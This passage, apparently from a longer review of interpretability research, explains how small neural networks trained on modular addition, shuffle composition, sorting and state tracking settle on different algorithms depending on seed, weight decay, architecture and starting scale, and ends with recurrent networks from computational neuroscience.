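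To count the frequencies, Schiffman first isolated the part of the internal activity that the task depends on. Keeping only this part preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to about chance. He then fitted a linear map that turns the average activity for each answer c into the average activity for c + 1. A wave of frequency k appears in this map as a rotation by k/53 of a full turn, so the number of distinct rotations is the number of frequencies.

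When the networks generalised, each already had several frequencies, although one would have been enough, and the sets differed between seeds. Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay on, and the number of frequencies grew towards the maximum of 26. The relevant part of the activity expanded from about 15 dimensions to 50. When he trained copies of the networks from epoch 900 with weight decay off, their number of frequencies remained stable. Both branches kept dropout, which randomly silences units during training, so dropout cannot account for the difference.

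The added frequencies were redundant. The number of dimensions needed for full accuracy barely changed during the extended training, but the number that had to be removed to destroy performance rose sharply. Long after accuracy had stopped improving, the networks therefore moved towards the mixture with the largest margin in the p = 7 example. The experiment does not establish that they reached the maximum margin, because it counts frequencies without showing that their strengths are equal, and the formula for the largest margin does not apply to transformers.

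Schiffman explains the growth as a search for the smallest weights. Let αₖ be the strength of frequency k, and suppose the squared size of the weights is the sum of the αₖ². The lead over a neighbouring wrong answer is the sum of αₖ(1 − cos(2πk/p)), which has to stay above some threshold. The smallest weights that meet this condition make each αₖ proportional to 1 − cos(2πk/p), which is positive for every frequency, so all of them are active. Spreading the same total strength over more frequencies reduces the sum of squares. For example, one wave of strength 1 contributes 1 to the sum, while two waves of strength ½ contribute only ½ in total.

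This derivation considers only one wrong answer. For p = 7, its solution puts 54% of the strength on frequency 3 and 11% on frequency 1, which gives a lead of 1.5 over the neighbouring answers but only 1.0 over the others. The conclusion becomes stronger if we require the same lead over all wrong answers. The six leads always add up to seven times the total strength, so the required lead sets a minimum total. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the strengths are equal.

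Schiffman used the same account to predict how long grokking takes. Stronger weight decay and a larger p, which provides more frequencies, should both shorten the delay between memorising and generalising. In two-layer transformers with 12 seeds per setting, the delay was nearly inversely proportional to weight decay. With two constants fitted to the data, his formula also matched the delays for p between 31 and 101, which fell from roughly 4,300 steps to 900 as p increased. Networks with p = 17 or less did not generalise within 50,000 steps.

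A larger p also means more training examples, which could have been the real cause. Schiffman therefore kept p at 31 and added examples in other ways, for instance by giving each number two or three interchangeable names. The delay stayed within about a third of the prediction for p = 31. Predictions based on the number of examples were wrong by a factor of two to four.

Weight decay can remove frequencies instead of adding them. In the two-layer networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), only frequencies that cross a threshold set by weight decay survive, and the random starting weights help determine which ones do.

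### The answer depends on how we measure weight size

Schiffman's derivation assumes that a wave's strength is proportional to the weights that produce it. That would be true if only one layer had to change to make a wave stronger. In the quadratic network, the weights for a, for b and for the answer all grow together, so a neuron's strength is proportional to the cube of their size. Under the usual penalty, the sum of squared weights, splitting a strength of 1 equally between two neurons then raises the total penalty from 1 to 1.26.

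This can change which circuit is optimal. With p = 53 and eight equal neurons for each frequency, a network could use all 26 frequencies or a well-chosen 13 (1, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11, 13, 15, 16, 17, 24 and 25). When the strengths sum to one, the margin is 1.02 with all 26 and 0.88 with the 13. But for the same sum of squared weights, the network with 13 frequencies can have 1.41 times the total strength, which makes its margin 22% larger than that of the all-frequency network. The all-frequency network from the proof is therefore not the best one under the ordinary measure of weight size.

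Morwani and colleagues chose the L₂,₃ norm because dividing the same output among more neurons leaves it unchanged, which allowed them to combine the best neurons into a full network. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, the sum of squared weights has this property, because doubling a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and its sum of squares by 4. Ordinary weight decay might therefore favour a similar solution, but the theorem does not cover ReLU. When they trained a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty, its neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies, but each had only about 90% of its squared strength at its main frequency. A study by He and colleagues found that ReLU neurons also pick up weak waves at multiples of their main frequency.

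The quadratic activation is not typical in practice either. He et al. report that it often makes training unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned starting weights outgrow the rest. Architecture also affects the scores. In their network, a and b pass through the same incoming weights, and a balanced mixture of all frequencies produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. With a quadratic activation, the right answer's score exceeds the scores at these peaks by only half as much as it exceeds those of the other wrong answers.

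The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every question, so it does not explain why a network trained on only half of them, like Schiffman's, answers the other half correctly.

Even where the theorem applies, the circuit is optimal only relative to the size of its weights. A circuit that uses a single frequency is as accurate as one that uses all 26, and it is better if the goal is to use few neurons, since it needs 8 quadratic neurons and the construction in the proof needs 208. But if the number of neurons is fixed, spreading them across more frequencies is better. He and colleagues compared hand-built networks that had 128 neurons each and the same weight scale. Networks that used more frequencies had a lower loss, and the full set gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers.

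## Which parts of the modular-addition circuit are left to chance?

Training on modular addition reliably produces neurons that each carry one wave, with matching shifts in the incoming and outgoing weights. The max-margin proof explains both properties, but it doesn't determine which neuron carries which frequency or, when a network uses only a few frequencies, which ones it uses. Transformers may also have more than one way of combining the waves.

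### The contest within a neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with a random size and shift. He et al. worked out how one frequency comes to dominate in a two-layer network with quadratic activations, small starting weights and all p² addition problems in the training data.

While the weights are small, the frequencies grow independently of one another. Let α be the size of one frequency in a neuron's incoming weights and β its size in the outgoing weights. Let D be the mismatch between the shift of the outgoing wave and twice the shift of the incoming wave. Then, approximately,

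growth rate of α = 2p αβ cos D

growth rate of β = p α² cos D

Both waves grow fastest when D is zero and shrink when D is more than 90 degrees. Training also brings them closer to alignment, and does so faster when they are larger.

A frequency that is twice as large in both layers grows four times as fast, so small differences become large. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron are perfectly aligned and one starts 10% larger. By the time the larger one has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has grown only about tenfold.

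He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably wins. Their experiments show that a larger starting size also helps, but their proof doesn't cover this. The seed sets both quantities, so it effectively determines which frequency wins before training begins. A second paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), proves that under suitable random starting weights, every frequency has the same chance of winning a given neuron.

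Each neuron's frequency is random, but the overall distribution is predictable in a wide network. With 512 neurons and 11 frequencies, about 47 neurons should learn each frequency, give or take 6 or 7. Different seeds then produce the same set of frequencies but assign them to different neurons.

The shifts are also partly left to chance. Training fixes the relation between a neuron's incoming and outgoing shifts, but the incoming shift can take any value. Each neuron also adds unwanted terms to the scores, and these cancel only if the shifts of different neurons are well spread around the circle. Random shifts are harmless because there are enough of them to spread out this way. In hand-built networks with 128 neurons for p = 23, He and colleagues measured a loss of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the shifts covered the whole circle and 4.82 when they covered only a fifth of it.

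### When a network learns only a few frequencies

Chance matters more in networks that use only a few frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) lists the frequencies that networks with four different seeds learned for addition modulo 113. The last column of the table shows the margin each set would have if its waves had equal strengths that sum to one.

| Seed | Frequencies | Margin at equal strengths |
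|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 0.14 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. The sets also differ in margin, and all of them are far below the 1.01 that a network could reach with all 56 frequencies. But even the worst set has more than 90 times the 0.0015 margin of a single wave.

The margin depends on how the frequencies relate to one another. On an 11-hour clock, an equal mixture of frequencies 1 and 2 has a margin of 0.37, while an equal mixture of 1 and 3 has a margin of 0.65. Frequencies 1 and 2 both give high scores to the answers next to the right one, and frequency 3 gives those answers much lower scores.

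He et al. found the same kind of variation when they compared all possible sets of frequencies of a given size for p = 23. Among sets of four, the standard deviation of the loss was about half the average loss. Among sets of eight, it was more than three times the average, so a few sets had much higher losses than the rest.

Still, a random choice is usually good enough for correct answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, proves this for m equally strong waves with random frequencies. If n is the number of hours on the clock, the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

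m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six randomly chosen frequencies are enough to give a lead of 0.1 per wave with 90% probability when n = 113, and nine are enough when n = 11,300. Training therefore doesn't have to find a special set.

The architecture strongly influences how many frequencies a network learns. Networks with one hidden layer and no attention learn all of them if the inputs are one-hot encoded, meaning each number has its own fixed slot. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies drops to roughly log n if the network instead learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents each input. Adding a second hidden layer has a similar effect, but they don't know why.

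### The order in which frequencies appear

The inputs can also favour some frequencies over others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that start from very small weights. At first, all neurons are dormant, meaning their weights are too small to affect the output noticeably. Each neuron's weights slowly turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. Eventually one neuron becomes active, its weights grow rapidly, and the loss drops. The weights of the dormant neurons then turn to reduce the error that is left.

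For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number *a* by a fixed list of *p* values, shifted by *a* places. They showed that dormant neurons first align with the largest wave in this list. Once the network has learned that wave, the remaining dormant neurons align with the next largest. The second step of the argument assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once.

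In one experiment with p = 20, the list was the sum of three waves, with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. A network with 18 neurons learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5. The theory also gives a lower bound on the wait before each new frequency. Halving a wave's size makes this bound eight times as large, other things being equal.

One-hot encoding represents each number as a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. This list contains every frequency at the same amplitude, so the random starting weights, rather than the inputs, determine which frequencies the network uses.

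### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that even the algorithm can differ. They trained small transformers on addition modulo p = 59. In the networks they analysed most closely, the embeddings place the numbers on circles, one for each frequency k. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p.

The Clock is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds angles by multiplying coordinates. Its score for a candidate answer c is

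cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which has the coordinates

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might identify a slice of pizza. To do this it has to double the angle, and ReLU neurons can manage that with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is approximately

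|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With p = 59 there are no exact opposites, but for 0 and 29 the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 1. At frequency 2 it is 0.999, so a second circle can make up for the first. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined, one circle alone gave the right answer for 32.8% of questions, and three together did so for more than 90%.

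*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first is how much the right answer's score depends on the difference a − b, on a scale from 0, if the difference determines the score completely, to 1, if it has no influence. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The second is how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

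Whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza depends largely on its attention. Learned attention can multiply information about a with information about b, as the Clock requires. Zhong and colleagues blended it with fixed, equal attention in varying proportions. Mostly fixed attention produced the Pizza and mostly learned attention produced the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

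So away from the boundary, the training setup rather than the seed appears to determine the algorithm. Some networks near the boundary had measurements between those of the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues proposed that these networks run the Clock on some of their circles and the Pizza on others, but they did not analyze any of them individually to check. They did find networks that run several copies of the Pizza in parallel.

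These two algorithms also cover only a minority of the networks that learned the task. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for future study.

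### One algorithm or two?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They took trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined what each group receives before the ReLU.

Their theory assumes that each neuron receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. If these two waves have the same shift in every neuron, the group's activity depends only on the sum of two points on a circle. As a and b vary, it fills a flat disc, and this is the geometry of the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the activity keeps all four coordinates,

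(cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb)

and forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the disc, so the Pizza's geometry is a projection of the torus.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the Clock network has a disc too. In the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, just as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

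The theorem alone can't establish this, because its assumption excludes the Clock, whose neurons would receive waves in a + b, so the evidence has to come from measurements. Across hundreds of networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which input pair activates each neuron most strongly. With both fixed and learned attention, a and b were equal or close together in most of these pairs. The two distributions differed by about 0.02, a small but statistically significant amount. On the same measure, each differed by roughly 0.1 from the distribution for a network without attention that simply adds the embeddings.

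This is good evidence that both kinds of transformer begin with nearly the same geometry, but it doesn't explain all the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. When they kept only one circle of each network, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. If both networks run the same algorithm, something after the shared first step must cause this difference.

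The disc results from how the network combines its inputs, not from the random seed. Zhong and colleagues proved that any sum of waves in a and b that treats the two inputs alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). If a network adds the embeddings before its first neurons, this factor is unavoidable at that stage. Networks that receive the embeddings side by side can avoid it, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that they learn a torus and respond almost equally strongly to all input pairs.

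McCracken and colleagues propose a broader description that covers both algorithms. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and combining them leaves only one. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

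Waves can narrow down the candidates in a similar way. Suppose the right answer on a seven-hour clock is 0 and every wave peaks there. The wave of frequency 1 is positive only at 6, 0 and 1, the wave of frequency 2 only at 3, 0 and 4, and the wave of frequency 3 only at 2, 0 and 5. Only 0 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, and the procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. To test this description, they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks with one to four layers, and accuracy usually remained perfect.

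This description is broad, but it does exclude some circuits. The lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built gives the right answers without using waves, so it would not qualify. But the claim about approximate cosets adds little to the claim that neurons carry waves, because any ReLU neuron that receives a single wave will be active near the wave's peaks.

For addition modulo 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets are exact remainder classes. The approximate Chinese remainder theorem accounts for this pattern, which the presence of waves alone would not explain. The pattern also means that frequencies are not all equally likely across random seeds in these networks.

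However, the description doesn't specify how a network combines a with b, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. For the inputs 0 and 29 modulo 59, the right answer's score at frequency 1 is 1 under the Clock and 0.03 under the Pizza. Because the description fits both, we can't use it to predict which inputs will have weak answers. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ at this level, and compare them to two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. Their evidence supports a shared strategy, but showing that the networks share an algorithm in the sense Zhong and colleagues meant would require a closer match in the intermediate steps.

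### The same dispute over shuffled cards

A similar disagreement arose over networks that learn to combine shuffles. Given two shuffles of five cards, the network has to identify which of the 120 possible shuffles has the same effect as doing one and then the other. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

Chughtai and colleagues described an algorithm that generalises the Clock. It takes the matrices that one of the group's representations assigns to the two shuffles and multiplies them together. For each candidate answer c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This total is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix.

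The most closely studied network used two representations. The first is +1 if the shuffle amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if it amounts to an odd number. The second consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Together, the scores predicted from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Keeping only this part reduced the test loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The network learned the first representation around epoch 250 and the second around epoch 50,000.

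Other networks also used representations, but which ones they used, how many, and in what order varied with the seed and the training settings. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form, meaning that networks draw on the same family of circuits, but not in the strong form, which would require them to learn the same circuits from that family. By contrast, the max-margin network for this task uses all six non-trivial representations. The comparison is only suggestive, because that result is for quadratic activations and the network here used ReLU.

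In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the circuits rely on subgroups, which are smaller collections of shuffles in which combining any two gives another in the same collection. For example, 24 of the 120 shuffles of five cards leave the top card in place. The full set splits into five blocks of 24, called cosets, according to where the top card goes. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the combined shuffle must be one of the 24 that move the top card to fifth place. The network can identify the answer from several such clues without multiplying matrices.

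*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that connects the two accounts. Each shuffle's 4 × 4 matrix rearranges five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card, so the same weights can encode both a matrix and information about which card goes where. Each neuron in the circuit corresponds to a pair of these vectors and compares the two along a direction that all the neurons share. Wu and colleagues proved that, for certain representations, the right answer has the highest score whatever this direction is, so the direction can be left to chance.

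Wu and colleagues then tested how complete the explanations are. They used each one to build an idealised version of a trained network, then calculated how far the right answer's score leads the others in it and the most its scores could differ from the real network's. Wherever the lead exceeds this limit by enough, the real network must be right. A bad explanation can make the guaranteed accuracy too low, but never too high. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give its exact accuracy, so a good explanation should provide a guarantee with less computation.

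For 45 of 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the combined explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and calculating this guarantee was three times as fast as checking every pair. Without the new structure, the two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. This suggests that each was incomplete rather than wrong.

For about half of the networks, even the combined explanation could not guarantee an accuracy above 0%. This failure doesn't show whether these networks contain the same circuit with too much noise for the proof to work, or something else.

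## Can one training recipe produce different algorithms?

The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how closely we compare them. Networks that sort numbers are easier to tell apart, because a single ablation divides them into two groups. In this task, changing only the random seed can change which algorithm a network learns, and the algorithm affects which lists the network can sort.

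### Two ways to sort a list

The transformers that Gatmiry and colleagues trained write the sorted list one number at a time, so at each step they must find the next larger number. Given 23, 7, 40 and 19, for example, they must write 19 after 7. One attention layer is enough for this, but these transformers had two layers, each with one attention head. A head assigns weights to all earlier positions and passes on the weighted average of their contents.

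The networks soon sorted perfectly, and training continued for 60,000 steps, until the loss was close to zero. Every trained network failed without its first attention layer. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network single-stage if it still works without the second attention layer and two-stage if it does not, and no network fell in between.

In a single-stage network, most of the attention falls on the next larger number, but some falls on other nearby numbers. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers receive a noticeable share. The later layers then appear to pick the right one from these, even when another number received the most attention.

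In a two-stage network, the two attention layers specialise by the size of the gap to the next number. Gatmiry and colleagues showed this by forcing each layer's attention onto a wrong number and checking whether the network then wrote that number. It nearly always did when they redirected the second layer, whatever the gap. When they tested the first layer's direct route to the output, the network sometimes wrote the wrong number if the gap was 1 and almost never if the gap was 20. Two-stage networks also differ from one another, since most could predict the next number without the second layer when the gap was 1, but a minority could not.

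At intermediate gaps, the first layer seems to guide the second. When the current number was 250 and the experimenters forced the first layer's attention onto a larger number, the second layer's attention usually peaked between the two. The first layer's target therefore acts as a rough upper bound on the next number. This fits the layers' accuracy at ordinary gaps, where the first layer attends most strongly to the right number about 86% of the time and the second about 99.5%.

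These differences help explain why only the two-stage networks sort longer lists, which have smaller gaps. If a list contains K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbouring values is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 128, the average gap is 7.6 for a list of 16 and 2.0 for a list of 64. At eight times the training length, the number of candidates rises to 8.7 in single-stage networks but only to 3.1 in the first layer of two-stage networks.

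The weakness of single-stage networks comes partly from their training data. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers between 1 and 256 could handle runs of consecutive integers. But networks of both types failed at large gaps between numbers when they were trained on long lists, which rarely contain such gaps.

### Steering the outcome with the starting weights

The experimenter chooses the scale, or typical size, of the random starting weights. Gatmiry and colleagues tried several combinations of scales and trained 100 seeds for each, using lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 128.

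| Scale of first layer | Scale of second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

They suggest that the layer with the larger weights receives larger gradients at first and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer learns to sort before the second starts to contribute, little error remains to train the second. Consistent with this, the second attention layer of single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to output.

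All three conditions used the same task, loss and optimiser. So unless the two algorithms are equally good by some fixed objective, every run in at least one condition learned the worse one. Their training losses are nearly equal, but Gatmiry and colleagues did not compare their margins or weight sizes, so one could still be better by those measures.

In a separate set of runs, none of 775 networks switched to the other algorithm when training was extended from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, although 16 stopped sorting correctly. By contrast, Schiffman's modular-addition networks kept gaining frequencies under weight decay long after they had solved the task.

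Changing both scales together had a less regular effect. With very small starting weights, each algorithm appeared in about half of the runs. With very large ones, nearly all networks were single-stage. Between these extremes, the more common algorithm changed from scale to scale without a clear trend.

### When the simpler solution is better

The two-stage solution, which most seeds miss, loses its advantage when the architecture changes slightly. With an embedding of 64 numbers and two attention heads per layer instead of one, every network was single-stage and sorted longer lists. Even one-layer networks did so if they had two heads. The failure on longer lists is therefore specific to single-stage networks with one head.

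The advantage can also reverse on a closely related task, finding the smallest number in a list. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture on lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Again, only some networks needed the second attention layer, but on this task the single-stage networks performed better on longer lists.

Each solution has its own weak spot. Two-stage networks make mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, which becomes common as lists grow. Single-stage networks have more trouble with duplicates. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of a score, so if the minimum has score s₁ and each of n copies of the runner-up has score s₂, the minimum receives more attention than all the copies together only if

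s₁ − s₂ > log n

For ten copies, the lead must be at least 2.3. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer helps make such sharp distinctions, but they have not tested this explanation.

In a third task, the network receives a set of coin values and a sum, and must repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a sum of 30, it should write 18, 6, 1 and 0. The networks trained on sets of eight coins. Networks with different seeds depended on the second attention layer to varying degrees, rather than splitting into two clean groups. Those that depended on it more tended to do better with larger sets, though the correlation was weaker than in sorting.

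Each solution handles some inputs badly, and it generalises poorly if those inputs become more common off-distribution. So neither the simpler nor the more complex solution is better in general.

### Following objects through a series of shuffles

The sorting networks are tiny and learn from scratch. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found a similar split in language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The models had to track three or five objects through up to 100 shuffles and give the objects' order after each shuffle. The training data came from a million random sequences, and in most experiments the models had already learned to predict ordinary text.

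A model could apply the shuffles one at a time, but if each took one layer, 100 shuffles would need 100 layers. There is a shorter way, because the grouping of the shuffles does not affect the result:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

A model can combine neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 128 shuffles. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

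Other models first use a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. The parity of the final order depends only on how many of the shuffles are odd, so a model can calculate it in a few layers. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and the model then finds which of the remaining orders is correct by combining shuffles in growing groups, as in the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues call this the parity-associative algorithm.

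They used four kinds of evidence to tell the algorithms apart.

- **Restoring activity.** They changed the first shuffle of a sequence, which changed the answer, and then copied activity from the original run back into the model, at one layer and for all positions up to a chosen point. In associative models, the stretch they had to restore to recover the original answer roughly doubled from layer to layer. In parity-associative models, restoring activity in the middle layers often produced answers with the wrong parity, because the model had already computed the parity from the changed sequence.
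- **Reading out parity.** A simple linear classifier could read the parity from early layers of parity-associative models. In associative models, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all.
- **Errors on long sequences.** As sequences grew longer, parity-associative models went on giving orders of the right parity after they had begun to get the exact order wrong. In associative models, both kinds of accuracy dropped at the same length.
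- **Attention.** Some heads in parity-associative models attended mainly to odd shuffles. With three objects, the clearest such head favoured odd shuffles at about 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the closest match in an associative model.

The two tests, restoring activity and reading out parity, always gave the same classification. Li and colleagues caution that the tests detect signs each algorithm should produce, and that the real mechanism may be more complicated. The evidence rules out step-by-step simulation more firmly than it establishes the details of either algorithm.

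The order of the training data alone could change which algorithm a model learned. Architecture and earlier training affected how likely each algorithm was, while model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they had not.

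Training a model on a preparatory task first could determine which algorithm it learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Untrained models always learned the associative algorithm if they first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents with statistical topics. Documents made of random items had no such effect.

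Associative models generally handled longer sequences and learned faster than models that learned the parity shortcut. They also generally reached a lower training loss, so the shortcut tended to be the worse solution even by the training objective. The shortcut does help early in training, though, since the models that used it learned the parity for all 100 positions before they learned to predict the exact order.

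### Two peaks in performance

If different seeds lead to different solutions, the networks' scores may form separate clusters. Few networks then score near the average, and a single run can be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that this clustering explains some cases of emergence, in which an ability seems to appear suddenly as models get larger.

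Researchers trained transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. The smallest networks all failed the test. Above a certain size, some seeds did well and others badly, with few in between. Increasing the size further gradually raised the proportion of successful seeds and their average accuracy.

A made-up example shows how this can look like a sudden jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing network sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises steadily from 9% to 81%. But someone who trains one network at each size will see only scores of 0% or 90%, perhaps in the order 0, 0, 90, 90, 90. The ability then seems to appear suddenly at the third size, although the chance of success rises by the same 20 points at every step.

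On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found that scores rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and jumped for others. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so each curve is in effect a series of independent draws. The most common score on the addition task also jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually.

They did find real thresholds, however. Successful runs on the addition task appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two heads per layer when depth was fixed. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. The threshold therefore marks where success becomes possible, and a single series of runs will usually place it at too large a size.

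Some researchers attribute sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured a continuous quantity, the loss on each answer's worst digit, and still found the two clusters.

They then tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing language model with half a billion parameters. Training it repeatedly from scratch would have been too expensive, so they replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights 80 times and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored 25%, the level of random guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all copies scored about 25% or higher.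 A version with 1.5 billion parameters already did so at 10%. These runs share most of their starting weights, so they probably understate how much fully independent runs would vary.

Scores alone can't show that two clusters use different algorithms, since the low-scoring networks may have failed to learn any algorithm. Another of their experiments comes closer to showing this because it tests two specific rules. Networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" One rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other is to move the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules fit all the training questions. They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second rule produces a grammatical question.

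Zhao and colleagues also included statements that the networks only had to copy, and varied the share with a nested structure, which encourages the main-verb rule. When 90% of these statements were nested, most six-layer networks applied the main-verb rule every time, but some applied the first-verb rule every time. With some random seeds, networks learned the first-verb rule even when all the copied statements were nested. Three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Here the larger networks differed more sharply from one another because they had enough capacity to learn a complete rule.

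### Recurrent networks: the same task, different dynamics

The largest samples of trained networks come from computational neuroscience. Researchers train recurrent networks on tasks like those used in animal experiments, then compare the networks' activity with brain recordings. If networks can solve a task in many different ways, a match between one network and a brain is weaker evidence of how the brain solves it.

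In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 seeds for each of the 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. In one task, a network receives occasional signals of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the latest signal on each.

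The networks typically stored each of the eight possible combinations of signals as a stable resting point, and these points were arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable points between the corners directed the activity from one corner to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew each network as a graph whose nodes are the stable and unstable points and whose links show where the activity goes after a small push. The graphs were very similar across architectures. The networks also shared most of their basic dynamics in the other two tasks, producing a wave of a given frequency and adding up a noisy signal.

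The shape of the activity varied much more. The comparison measured how closely a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. Networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In the adding task, some untrained networks were more similar to trained ones than trained networks with different activation functions were to each other, so this measure partly reflects the architecture rather than what the network has learned.

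The shared graphs don't prove that there is only one solution. The method can compare only networks with the same number of resting points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left out the exceptions, which were less than 10% of the networks but the most likely to work differently. Ordinary training runs can also miss solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) deliberately searched for alternatives and found networks that solve classic tasks without such resting points.

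Turner and colleagues, who had found several solutions in networks of two neurons, also trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 neurons on each of three tasks. They let each network's activity run for much longer than the task required, then reduced its dynamics to a small graph. Many networks shared a graph, so the solutions fell into a limited number of types.

| Task | Most common types | Share of the 400 networks |
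|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a time interval | 4 | 93% |
| Say which of two intervals is longer | 4 | 88% |
| Say which of two pulses is stronger | 8 | 69% |

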